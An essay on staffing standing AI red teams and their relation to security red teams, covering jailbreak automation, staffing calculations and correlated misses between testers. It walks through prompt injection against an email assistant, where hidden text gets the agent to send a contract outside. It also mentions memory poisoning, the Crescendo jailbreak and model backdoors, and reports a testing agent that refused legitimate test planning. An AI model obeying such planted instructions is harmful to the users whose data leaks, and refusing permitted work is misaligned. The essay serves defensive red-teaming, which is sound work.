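# Standing Red Teams for AI in Companies and Government: Separate Security and AI Teams as a Backup

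## What red teams, security operations and AI teams do

A red team is a group that an organisation authorises to attack its systems, staff or plans as a real adversary would, then report which attacks worked so that others can fix the weaknesses. Government agencies and companies have run such attacks on their own computer networks for decades. More recently, some have set up red teams for artificial intelligence, which attack AI models and the products that contain them. Some of these are standing teams with permanent staff, while others are hired or assembled for a single test.

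The people who could do this work are usually specialists in computer security or AI. Security specialists know how intruders get into networks and accounts, while AI specialists know how models fail, sometimes in ways that have no close counterpart in ordinary software. An organisation that wants both kinds of knowledge has to decide whether to keep one team or two and, if two, what each should do when the other misses something. Several terms need defining first, because people in the field use them loosely.

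### Attackers and defenders

The US government's current definition is in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), under *red team*. It describes a team that emulates a possible adversary's attack to improve the organisation's security, by demonstrating both the impact of successful attacks and "what works for the defenders". People tend to forget the part about the defenders, but an attack that somebody noticed and stopped is worth reporting, just as a successful one is. A finding is a weakness that the team has demonstrated and reported.

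NIST's *Red Team Blue Team Approach* defines the blue team as the group that defends an organisation's information systems against mock attackers, over a significant period and under rules that a neutral group referees. The same entry records another usage, in which a "blue team" is a set of reviewers who inspect a customer's network and recommend repairs, often before any red team arrives.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) governs the simulated attacks that large banks and certain other financial firms must undergo. It defines the blue team as the staff who defend the firm and do not know about the test. Their typical tasks cover the security operation centre, IT infrastructure, the helpdesk and incident handling. The Commission reasons that staff who expected an attack would be more alert than usual, which would make the result misleading.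 Only a small "control team" manages the test from inside the firm. The Commission also distinguishes these tests from ordinary penetration tests, which often look for technical faults in a single system, whereas a red team test simulates a targeted attack on the whole organisation, including its people and procedures.

Red and blue teams can also work together in the open and compare what each of them sees. This is purple teaming.

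Security operations (SecOps) is the daily work of monitoring systems, detecting intrusions and responding to them. Larger organisations run it from a security operations centre. A NIST control reproduced in myctrl.tools' *IR-4(14) Security Operations Center* describes the centre as the focal point for network defence, staffed by security analysts, incident responders and systems security engineers. ISACA's *How to Build a Great SOC* defines the centre by its ability to detect and respond to threats in real time.

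SecOps staff have the skills and daily routine of defenders, but managers who plan to have "security" attack the company's AI may be picturing them. Within security, the red team plays the adversary. It attacks networks, accounts, software and staff, which tests whether SecOps staff notice. If the same people attacked and kept watch, the exercise could not test detection, because they would already know where to look. Under a similar Commission precaution, the specialists who research likely attackers before a test may not perform blue team tasks for the same firm at the same time.

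An AI red team also plays the adversary, but its members are experts in AI who attack models and the products that use them. It is separate from the team that builds the models, and may or may not be part of the security department.

### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours red and blue to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for the enemy. *Why Red Teams Play a Central Role in Helping Organizations Secure AI* (Fabian and Crisp, 2023) quotes the writer Micah Zenko, who dates the term "red team" to the early 1960s and to simulations that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed and the Pentagon used to evaluate strategic decisions. Red stood for the Soviet Union. The purpose was to find weaknesses in one's own plans by having someone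 argue and act for the other side. That tradition continued after the attacks of September 2001, when the CIA created a unit called Red Cell and the US Army began to train officers to challenge assumptions.

Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, the US National Security Agency pioneered red teams that assessed classified systems by simulating attackers. In the 1990s, "tiger teams" of hired experts did much the same for other organisations. After 2001, the tests expanded from isolated technical checks to simulated attacks that might include entering a building or deceiving an employee.

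Corporate AI red teams followed in the late 2010s. Microsoft dates its own to 2018, though CSO Online's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) gives 2019. In SC Media's *An inside look at Microsoft’s AI Red Team*, its founder, Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, calls it the industry's first. The team began by attacking machine learning systems much as security staff attacked everything else. In 2022, it got early access to GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and found that its tools, procedures and catalogue of failures no longer worked. The likely attacker had also changed, since a teenager with time and imagination could now find a flaw by typing. Microsoft's security testers began working with colleagues who tested for harm to society, and the company added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. Google described its own dedicated AI red team in July 2023. By June 2026, Anthropic,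 OpenAI and Nvidia also had such teams, according to CSO Online.

### Three activities under one name

The term "AI red teaming" has broadened as the field has grown. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticizes its use for a wide range of practices, some of them hard to distinguish from routine safety benchmarking. Practitioners also define it differently. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at outsourcing firms described their work as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while a risk management expert compared red teaming to content moderation done in advance. The term covers at least these three activities, so a report that a company "has red teamed its model" could refer to any of them.

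**Simulating an attacker from start to finish.** The team plays a particular attacker with a particular goal and tries to achieve it. *AI red teaming tradecraft*, a set of slides by Brunner, Fabian and colleagues about practice at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind, starts each scenario with the attacker's identity, goals and capabilities. Its example is a crime group that runs coordinated attacks to get past an automated abuse filter. Everything is in scope, and the simulated attacker picks the route that takes the fewest resources, so the team steals a password if that takes fewer resources than fooling the model.

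Some testers prompt a model for harmful output, such as abuse or bias, that breaks the developer's safety policy. Fabian and Crisp call this adversarial testing and expect the engineers who build a product to do an adequate amount of it themselves, with red team simulations as a supplement. An attacker needs only one way in, but *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) identifies the main objective of much AI red teaming as coverage, a view of every harm that a system might produce.

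**Measuring dangerous capabilities.** These tests measure how much a model would help someone cause severe harm. Siva Kumar's example is a recipe for turning botulinum toxin into an aerosol. Microsoft checks that a model cannot supply such a recipe before customers get access to the model. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that red team exercises typically end once harmful content appears and rarely compare it with what a motivated person could do using a web search. Without that comparison, a red team cannot tell how much the model added.

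Simulating an attacker from start to finish is the main subject here, because only that activity tests the defenders along with the model. It may also be the least practised of the three in AI. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 69 papers about security red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. All of the AI papers did, but none reported scanning a system for openings or exploiting an ordinary software flaw. The count probably exaggerates the gap, since published papers are an imperfect guide to what companies do in private, but it fits the complaint of Majumdar and colleagues that AI red teaming has shrunk to hunting for flaws in models.

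Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to go beyond simulated attacks and begin before anyone builds anything, by asking whether a project needs AI at all. That seems a sensible question for any project, but managers, lawyers and risk staff can ask it without being able to break into a server, so it gives little guidance on how to staff a team that can.

### An example: the email assistant

Suppose a company gives every employee an AI email assistant. The assistant reads incoming mail, can open any file the employee can open, and can write and send messages in the employee's name. It is an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of actions towards a goal. The company rents the underlying model from an outside developer and wrote the surrounding software itself. Its security operations centre watches logins, servers and network traffic.

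The security red team would start with familiar weaknesses. It might trick an employee into typing a password on a false login page, then use the stolen account to read that person's mail and have the assistant search the files. Or it might find a server left exposed to the internet with the assistant's access keys stored on it. Neither attack requires any knowledge of how a language model works. Fabian and Crisp expected most attacks on real AI systems to be ordinary ones like these, and Siva Kumar reports that traditional security exploits "still rule". These are judgements rather than counts, but they come from people who run AI red teams and would have some reason to emphasise more unusual attacks.

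The AI red team would exploit the model's tendency to treat text as instructions. It would use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads so that the system follows them. Fabian and Crisp describe an email with a paragraph in white text on a white background, which the recipient cannot see but the model reads. In their example, the hidden text is an instruction for an automated filter to classify a fraudulent message as legitimate. The red team could use the same method to instruct the email assistant to find the latest contract and send it to a given address.

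Testing for it takes patience, because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a security testing company, told CSO Online that an attack might succeed once in 100 tries, or 90 times in 100. At the lower rate, if each try is independent, a tester who sends the email ten times has less than a 10% chance of seeing it work, while a criminal who sends it to 500 employees has a better than 99% chance of at least one success. A security tester used to flaws that are either present or absent could easily give up too early.

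Now suppose the developers have anticipated hidden instructions, and the assistant ignores commands in any message from outside the company. The AI red team's email fails. The security red team can still steal an account, but that account opens only one junior employee's files. Together the teams can do more:

1. The security red team takes over the junior employee's account.
2. The AI red team writes a hidden instruction that the model reliably follows.
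3. They send it from the stolen account to the finance director, so that it arrives as internal mail.
4. The director's assistant finds the contract and sends it out, in the director's name.

Analysts in the operations centre see a valid login and an ordinary email from a senior staff member. The exercise tests, among other things, whether any of them become suspicious.

Fabian and Crisp note that some attacks on AI need access to internal systems, which only a malicious insider or a skilled intruder can get. Brunner and colleagues use this point to decide which tests a system needs. They say a classic security red team may be enough for a service that only gives access to a model, but a product with AI built into it needs security red teaming, AI red teaming and adversarial testing. The email assistant is a product of the second kind. Google's AI red team works closely with its security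 counterpart for this reason, and Microsoft's two teams increasingly do the same, though they are separate organisations.

### Two senses of backup

Companies that keep both teams sometimes describe one as a backup for the other, or both as a backup for the engineers. "Backup" can mean two things here, which require different preparations.

One kind of backup is a second search for flaws, in which a red team looks for what the engineers missed when they tested the email assistant before release. This helps more if the two groups tend to miss different flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that the engineers miss 20 of every 100 flaws and the red team would miss half of the 100. If the two sets of mistakes are unrelated, about 10 flaws survive both searches. But if the red team works from the engineers' list of test prompts, it may miss all 20 of the flaws they missed. The best argument for drawing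 the teams from different professions is that a security specialist and an AI specialist are less likely to miss the same flaws.

Backup can also mean a reserve for incidents. Suppose the email assistant begins sending contracts to strangers one night. SecOps can lock accounts and cut connections, but its analysts may not be able to tell a hidden instruction from a software fault. The company calls in the AI red team, which has written such instructions and can recognize them. This kind of backup requires people who answer the phone at night, have permission to see the logs and know whose orders to follow. NIST's definition of a red team includes none of these requirements, so a company that relies on the team for incidents has to agree on them with it beforehand.

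## Deciding whether to keep a standing team, and how large

A company can make such an agreement only with people who will still be around when the email assistant starts sending contracts to strangers. If it hires testers for three weeks each spring, it gets a second search for flaws once a year but has no reserve for the other 49 weeks, unless it pays an outside firm to stay on call. That is one argument for a standing team. The other arguments concern the testing itself, and some of them only show that a company should test more, which it can often do without employing anyone new.

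### Why one test a year is too few

Products keep changing after the testers leave. If the company updates its email assistant every two weeks, it releases 26 versions a year, and a yearly test examines only one of them. Most updates do no harm, and the results for one version are some guide to the next. But a flaw introduced by a random update will stay live for about six months on average before the next yearly test can catch it. Quarterly tests cut the average wait to six or seven weeks.

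An assistant with a memory can also change between updates, because what it has stored affects what it does next. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) lists "memory poisoning", in which an attacker gets a system to remember something false, among the newer attacks its AI red team has studied. Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026, and says it is moving from one-off assessments towards continuous governance. Tom Gillis of Cisco told CSO Online that nobody can now secure their infrastructure and hope it stays the same for 18 months. Both companies sell security products and gain if customers believe that security needs continuous work, but the argument from how often AI systems are released doesn't depend on their claims.

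Attackers also improve with repeated attempts. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test platform for AI agents with an automated attacker that revises its attacks over several rounds. Against agents working in simulated customer-management software, about 37% of attacks succeeded in the first round, over 85% within three rounds and nearly all after ten. A tester who tried each attack only once would have missed more than half of those that eventually succeeded. This is a reason to test persistently, but it doesn't prove that last year's test is out of date, because it measures improvement within a single session.

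The growth in known methods is better evidence for that. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes a testing tool with more than 45 attack methods and more than 450 ways to reword or disguise a prompt. It cites papers from 2024 and 2025 for the three methods in its main experiment, so a test report from early 2023 would have covered none of them.

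### How many tries it takes to see a failure

A clean test result may also be luck, since an attack such as the hidden email may work only once in 100 tries. Suppose an attack works with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that all n tries fail is (1 - p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 - (1 - p)^n

If an attack works 1% of the time, a tester has a 63% chance of seeing it work at least once in 100 tries, and a 95% chance in 300. If it works 0.1% of the time, the tester needs about 3,000 tries to reach 95%.

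When Microsoft checked MAI-Image-2, an image generator it launched in spring 2026, its staff looked through more than 2,000 generated images and found very few that might be harmful. Further testing suggested that these were random variation. By the formula, checking 2,000 images gives an 86% chance of finding a failure that happens once in 1,000 images, but only an 18% chance of finding one that happens once in 10,000. A popular image generator could produce 10,000 images very quickly.

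The formula can mislead a tester who repeats the same attack word for word. If the email assistant's filter recognises one phrase in the email, it will stop all 300 copies, and the tester will have learned only how the filter handles that phrase. Pete Bryan, technical lead of Microsoft's AI red team, told CSO Online that, for this sort of reason, systems need repeated evaluation under varying conditions.

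I don't think the randomness of an AI system's responses justifies a permanent team, though it is often cited as a reason for one. At five minutes a try, a person would need 25 hours to make 300 attempts at a single attack, so software should do the repetition, regardless of who employs the person running it.

### Flaws that stay open, and knowledge that leaves

Prompt injection can't currently be patched for good, as flaws in ordinary software usually can, because a model receives its instructions and the material it works on as the same kind of text. Drawing on their experience on Microsoft's AI red team, Bullwinkel, Minnich, Chawla and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that developers can mitigate some weaknesses but not eliminate them.

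Copilot Cowork, an agent that Microsoft released to all its business customers in June 2026, is a recent case. It sends emails and manages calendars, much like the email assistant. Microsoft acknowledges that web content can expose the agent to prompt injection, and relies on several partial defences. The agent treats outside material with caution, flags suspected attacks, and asks for approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user's original instructions gave permission. Any of these defences could weaken after an update, and the approval step could also weaken once users click "approve" out of habit, so someone has to keep testing the defences for as long as the product is in use.

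The last argument for a standing team is that when a team leaves, its knowledge goes too. Testers learn where the email assistant's access keys are, which teams change it without telling anyone, and which attacks nearly worked last year. Tori Westerhoff, a researcher on Microsoft's AI red team, says in Briefly's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* that her team sees everything from single product features to frontier models, and how the technology fits together across them. A contractor who tests one product for three weeks would not see how it fits with the rest.

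This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because it comes from a member of a standing team describing her own team's advantages. Some of the knowledge also goes out of date, as Microsoft's team found when GPT-4 made its old tools useless. A company can also write some of it down. Microsoft added a shared store of prompts and datasets to PyRIT, its free testing toolkit, and SecurityBrief US describes another Microsoft tool, RAMPART, which turns findings into repeatable tests. Knowledge of how the company works is harder to record and is probably the best reason to keep the same people.

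### The Dreadnode experiment

Much of the case against a standing team is that automated attacks have become cheap. Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company that sells tools for this work, had an AI agent attack Llama Scout, an open model that Meta released in April 2025. They gave the agent 68 goals, such as getting the model to write ransomware or a gender-biased job advertisement.

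A human operator described the goals in plain language and wrote no code. The agent chose among three attack methods. One, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the harmful request. The other two generate many versions of a prompt, drop the weak ones and refine the rest. The agent combined these methods with four kinds of disguise, such as role play or translation, or used no disguise. Another AI model wrote the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

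The agent ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 individual trials, in about three hours. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%, but their detailed results need a closer look:

| Result | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Model fully complied | 401 | 59.5% |
| Model partly complied | 20 | 3.0% |
| Model refused | 253 | 37.5% |
| Counted as findings | 573 | 85.0% |

Full and partial compliance add up to 421 attacks, or about 62%. The remaining 152 findings match the number that the tool rated as low severity, so the headline figure appears to include 152 refusals. 62% is still a poor result for the model, but buyers who compare tools by headline rate should check what counts as a success in each.

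AI judges are another weak point. Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that they can overrate severity or misclassify an answer, and their tool lets a person correct the result. Microsoft researchers have found significant problems with the validity of both AI judges and common red-teaming metrics.

Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent with expert testers. They say the running time was short because the set of attacks and goals was limited, and that a full assessment takes days. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* adds that success against a mid-size model from 2025 is weak evidence of how the agent would do against current frontier models. Dheekonda told the site that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, and new kinds of attack. The agent sometimes refused to plan a legitimate test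 because its underlying model treated the request as harmful.

For the email assistant, the experiment's choice of target matters most. It tested the Llama Scout model on its own, with no inbox, no files and no security staff watching it. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne compares a model to a car's engine and tells clients to test the whole car.

Checking the results also takes time. At ten minutes each, the 573 findings from three hours of attacks would take one person over 95 hours, or more than two working weeks. Help Net Security expects the valuable skill to become triage, deciding which findings are real risks for a particular product. That takes someone who knows the product, so attacks that produce this many findings may strengthen the case for keeping at least a few people permanently.

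### Contractors and shared teams

An outside firm that tests twenty clients may keep up with new attacks better than an in-house team that sees one company's products. It can also supply rare skills for the few weeks a year when a company needs them. Over the year covered by its 2026 report, even Microsoft worked with ten outside firms that have general expertise in AI risk and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

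Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argues that finding many of the most serious failures takes subject knowledge, languages or regional understanding that no single internal team can fully match. The same Microsoft announcement describes gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents and a network of specialists who can join particular operations. The argument is a notable concession from the head of a large standing team, but it supports adding outsiders to a permanent team more than replacing one.

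Contractors have to learn the systems each time. If that takes one week of a three-week test, a third of the company's fee goes to learning rather than testing. The company can reduce this waste by rehiring the same people, keeping good records, and scheduling tests around major changes as well as at regular intervals. For example, the day an email assistant gains permission to send messages on its own is a better time for a test than an arbitrary date.

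Organizations can compromise by sharing a red team. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes such an arrangement within a single company, in which the central AI red team tests the highest-risk systems before release and product teams test their own with tools and guidance from the experts. Several hospitals or small banks could share a team similarly if they can agree on who gets tested first and who may see the results.

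Small organisations will usually do best without a team of their own. Bryan told CSO Online that not every organisation will maintain a specialised AI red team, but that everyone who deploys AI needs to understand its risks. A sensible minimum for a small company with an email assistant would be:

- one named employee who owns the findings and has the authority to delay a release
- automated tests on every update, using a free toolkit such as PyRIT or a cloud provider's service
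- outside testers once a year and before any major new permission
- a contract with a firm that will answer the phone during an incident

The employee does not need to be an expert attacker, but does need enough time to read the results.

### Microsoft's workload and staff

Microsoft has published more than most companies about how much work a standing team does. Bullwinkel and colleagues reported in January 2025 that its AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations on more than 100 products since 2021. According to SC Media, 45% of the products were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants). About three quarters of the products were therefore built around a model rather than being models themselves.

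Microsoft's pace has since risen. It counted 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025. If it counted operations the same way in each publication, most of the 80 or so in its earlier count, which began in 2021, took place in 2024.

Even at this pace, the team cannot test everything. Its 100 operations come to about one for every 25 of the nearly 2,500 product and feature reviews in a year, or 4%. The comparison is rough, since the two counts cover different twelve-month periods and one operation can cover several products. But the ratio is close to the share of the email assistant's releases that a yearly test would reach. A standing team can still choose the riskiest 4% to test and return to it when something changes.

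The team's skills have broadened along with its workload. Ray (2024), in *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, reported that its members lived around the world and spoke 17 languages, including Flemish, Mongolian and Telugu. By June 2026 the team also had a psychologist and a bioweapons specialist. Microsoft needs this range because it releases general-purpose models to the public in many countries. A company whose only AI product is an internal email assistant does not need a bioweapons specialist. It should hire for the skills it needs every month, probably security and AI, and borrow people with other skills when it needs them.

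### Working out the number of people

A company can estimate how large an AI red team it needs from the work it expects. The numbers here are invented, and a company should replace them with figures from its own records once it has run a few operations.

Suppose the company plans 24 operations a year, and each takes 12 person-weeks, for example three people for four weeks. The 24 operations take 288 person-weeks. Retests of repaired flaws add 25%, or 72 person-weeks, for a total of 360. After holidays, illness, training and meetings, each employee has about 40 usable weeks a year, so the company needs 360 / 40 = 9 people.

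Suppose automation halves the work. The total falls to 180 person-weeks, the work of four and a half people, so the company needs five. It could instead keep all nine and run 48 operations.

But automation may not halve everything. Say the 12 person-weeks consist of two for planning, six for running attacks and four for checking and reporting the results. The answer then depends on which part shrinks:

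| Effect of automation | Person-weeks per operation | Yearly total with retests | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 360 | 9 |
| Halves all the work | 6 | 180 | 5 |
| Halves only the attacks | 9 | 270 | 7 |
| Halves the attacks but adds two weeks of checking | 11 | 330 | 9 |

In the last case, the company has bought a faster tool but still needs nine people. The Dreadnode agent produced many findings in an afternoon, so a manager should not promise to cut staff until the team has measured how long it takes to check such findings.

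The estimate also leaves no time for emergencies. If they take up four of each person's 40 weeks, the company needs ten people instead of nine. The estimate covers only the AI red team, so the company has to do the same calculation for its security red team.

The same method shows when a standing team is too much. A company that needs two operations a year has 30 person-weeks of work, or three quarters of one job. One person is unlikely to be expert in both security and AI, and the work stops when that person is ill or resigns. If four people is the smallest team that can survive a resignation, it has 160 usable weeks, enough for ten operations with retests. A company that needs far fewer would be paying for idle time. If automation does halve the work, the same four people could handle 21 operations, so a company would need about twice as many to keep them busy. Better tools therefore make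 a standing team harder to justify for a mid-size company.

### Staff who handle disturbing material

AI red teamers read and look at disturbing material as part of the job. The Llama Scout experiment, for example, produced self-harm instructions, a comparison of suicide methods and a stalking manual. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider caring for red teamers part of running a team, which includes letting them step away when they need to and giving them access to mental health support.

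Automation can make this worse for the people who remain. Testers who write their own prompts spend much of the day on planning and failed attempts. When software does that part, they check what it found, starting with the worst. In the Llama Scout experiment, the tool rated 232 findings as critical, and a reviewer who worked through them in order would see little else.

A manager can limit the hours that anyone spends on such reviews, rotate the work, and let people decline a subject without harm to their careers. This is fairly easy in a team of nine, but a team of two may have nobody else to take over the work, which is another reason for a small organisation to use outside testers. The testers will then see the material, so the contract should require the same protections for them.

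## Choosing between separate, linked and merged teams

Once a company knows roughly how many security and AI testers it needs, it must decide whether to put them in one team or two. A merged team has one leader, one work plan and both kinds of specialist. Linked teams keep their own staff but run some operations together. Separate teams plan and test alone, and may learn of each other's findings only from reports.

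### Arrangements at Google, Microsoft and Anthropic

Google's AI red team works beside its traditional red team. Daniel Fabian led both when Google announced the AI team in 2023. In Help Net Security's *Google's AI Red Team*, he explains that attacking machine learning takes specialist knowledge that the traditional team had not focused on. He thought it would be hard to find people who can both break into systems and poison a model, which means corrupting what it learns, and easier to pair a hacker with a machine learning specialist. This explains why Google needed both kinds of people, though a merged team could also have employed them.

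In Fabian's fictional example of a joint operation, the traditional red team compromises an employee and gets into Google's internal systems. The AI red team then uses this access to plant a backdoor in a model, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger later. *How Google Does It* (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026) reports that the two teams still collaborate regularly. The AI red team also draws on Google's threat intelligence units, Google DeepMind's research, and the Trust and Safety team's tests for abusive content.

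Microsoft's AI red team, a separate organisation from its security red team, has a wider remit than Google's, since Microsoft describes it as one of the first in the industry to cover both security and responsible AI, which includes harm to users. (The team's founder also gives 2018 as its starting year in his SC Media column, so CSO Online's 2019 is probably a mistake.)

Microsoft does not divide work between its teams by whether a flaw is in the AI or in other software. In one operation, its AI red team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program, in an application that used AI to process video. The old copy had a well-known weakness that could have let an attacker gain more privileges on the system. A security red team could have found this flaw, but an AI red team that only wrote prompts would have missed it.

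Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the work differently. Its Frontier Red Team mostly measures dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can design a bioweapon or run a large cyberattack. Heaton's *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* places the team in both the policy and research organisations. A 2026 Anthropic job advertisement mentions only the policy organisation, while the company's *Frontier Red Team* page lists it among the research teams. Policy is an unusual place for a red team, but it suits this one because the team's blog covers what frontier models mean for national security, and governments are among the main readers of such findings.

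In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a red team specialist to attack its products. The job was in its Safeguards team, which is separate from the Frontier Red Team, and involved looking for weaknesses ranging from flaws in product infrastructure to new kinds of abuse. If Anthropic sold the email assistant, this specialist would be more likely to attack it than anyone on the Frontier Red Team.

CSO Online reports that OpenAI and Nvidia have AI red teams, but not how those teams work with security or whom they report to. Its list doesn't include Meta, though Meta may still have one. A manager can't learn much from such a list, because Google's and Anthropic's red teams do quite different jobs under the same name.

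### The case for merging

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University and its Software Engineering Institute, argued for merging the teams in September 2025, mainly because attackers look for the weakest point in a system, whether that is in the model or the software. A team that may attack only one half cannot imitate them. In the email assistant example, each team could accurately report that its own attack achieved little, even though the combined attack would still put the finance director's contract at risk.

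They also point out that a system made of secure parts can still be insecure, and that the right controls can make a system secure even if some of its parts are not. The second point matters more for AI because developers can't fully eliminate prompt injection. Much of the email assistant's safety therefore depends on controls outside the model, such as limits on which files it can open and whether it may send mail without approval. Security staff have worked with controls like these for decades.

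Sinha and colleagues also argue that it is cheaper to extend what security red teams already have than to build it again for AI. Security red teams have written rules, procedures for reporting flaws, and toolkits such as Kali Linux and Metasploit, which put many attack tools in one place. AI red teams had mostly research code that nobody maintained. Sinha and colleagues note that security red teams adapted in the same way to the internet and to cloud services. Security red teams are also used to flaws that can't be fully fixed. Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, has no general fix, so the industry blocks known attacks and adds further layers of defence.

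Their example of poor reporting is less persuasive. Researchers found a way to extract training data from language models and told OpenAI, which fixed the flaw, but Google later released models with the same weakness. Better communication between companies might have prevented this, but merging two teams inside Google would have helped only if one of them already knew about the flaw.

Some US officials also want AI red teaming to build on older practice. Spring and Bawa's *AI Red Teaming*, written for CISA, the US agency responsible for the security of critical infrastructure, applies established software testing methods to evaluating AI.

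The evidence for merging the teams is weaker than the argument for it. Sinha and colleagues rely on the review in which each profession's papers left out much of what the other does. The AI papers also did not report any planning before the engagement or any analysis of vulnerabilities. A count of papers can't show which arrangement finds more flaws, because it records whether a paper mentioned a stage of work, not how well anyone did it. How the papers were sorted also explains part of the result, since a paper that attacked no AI component would hardly have counted as AI red teaming. The review does suggest that the two professions know different things, but that is as good a reason to keep two teams and have them talk as it is to merge them.

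Sinha and colleagues did not test a merged team against separate ones, and they use "merging" fairly loosely. They would accept a security red team with added AI experts or an AI red team with added security experts, and they end by asking for closer collaboration. Google's linked teams already do much of this.

### Objections to merging

Sinha and colleagues also describe the opposing view, that AI differs in kind from other software. Supporters of this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate rewards for people who find them. They worry that treating AI red teaming as a branch of cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on it while the technology is changing quickly. The Cipher Brief's *Why generative AI requires a new security testing strategy* argues that red teaming as security professionals understand it is inadequate for AI, which needs broader skills and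 a broader idea of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *How Red Teaming Goes Wrong in AI* (2024) similarly concludes that the most advanced models need more than "a tool recycled from cybersecurity".

Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers take the easiest route whether or not AI is different in kind. That is true, but some failures don't involve an attacker. CSO Online reports that Air Canada's customer service chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travellers. A customer relied on it, and the airline ended up in court. A red team that begins every exercise by choosing an adversary and a goal might never have tested for this.

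A merged team could still hire people who would. Sinha and colleagues recommend consulting psychologists about harm to users, and chemists or virologists about weapons. The harder problem is how the team would set its priorities. Suppose it runs 24 operations a year and its leader has spent 20 years investigating break-ins. If an urgent security problem takes up three of those operations, tests of how the chatbot treats distressed customers are likely to be among the first cut. A separate AI red team would have its own allotment of operations.

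### How much a second team adds

When a company merges the teams, it also loses a second search for flaws, and neither side of this debate measures that loss. The loss is smaller if the two teams would have missed the same flaws.

Let q1 be the share of flaws that the first team misses and q2 the share that the second team misses. If the misses are unrelated, both teams miss a share q1q2. If the teams tend to miss the same flaws, the share is larger:

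both miss = q1q2 + r·√(q1(1 - q1)q2(1 - q2))

Here r is the correlation between the two teams' misses, with each flaw scored 1 if a team misses it and 0 if the team finds it. The square root is the product of the two standard deviations. Multiplying it by r gives the covariance, the amount by which the rate of joint misses exceeds the rate expected if the teams' misses were independent.

If each team misses 30% of flaws, the formula becomes 0.09 + 0.21r:

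| Correlation between misses | Both teams miss | Share of the first team's misses that the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 0.75 | 24.8% | 17.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

At a correlation of 1, the company pays for a second team that finds nothing the first one misses. The correlation can also be negative, if each team is good at finding what the other misses. At about -0.43, the two teams in this example would together find everything.

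The teams' misses are likely to be correlated even if the teams never speak to each other, because some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half the flaws are easy and each team misses 10% of them, while half are hard and each team misses 50%. Each team then misses 30% overall. If they share no information, both miss 1% of the easy flaws and 25% of the hard ones. That averages 13% of all flaws, compared with 9% if their misses were uncorrelated. The correlation is about 0.19.

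*Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) showed that the benefit of combining methods for finding software faults depends on how good each method is and on how far their misses depend on each other. Earlier models of the same kind showed that even people who work fully independently can be expected to fail together more often than chance suggests. Deliberately choosing different methods can make joint failures rarer than chance suggests, if one method is strong where the other is weak.

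### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

In the best-known experiment on this question, published in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Engineers had proposed N-version programming, in which several people write the same program independently and a computer runs all the versions side by side and takes the majority answer. Calculations of how reliable this would be assumed that the versions would fail independently.

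Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the answers with those of a trusted reference program.

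Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, roughly ten times as often as the 127 or so expected if each program had failed at the same rate but independently of the others. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct mathematically but goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also shared several faults with others.

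Extra versions still helped. In about 92% of the tests where any of the 27 programs failed, only one did. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, reviewed the wider research and found clear evidence that using different versions improves reliability, but no agreement about how much.

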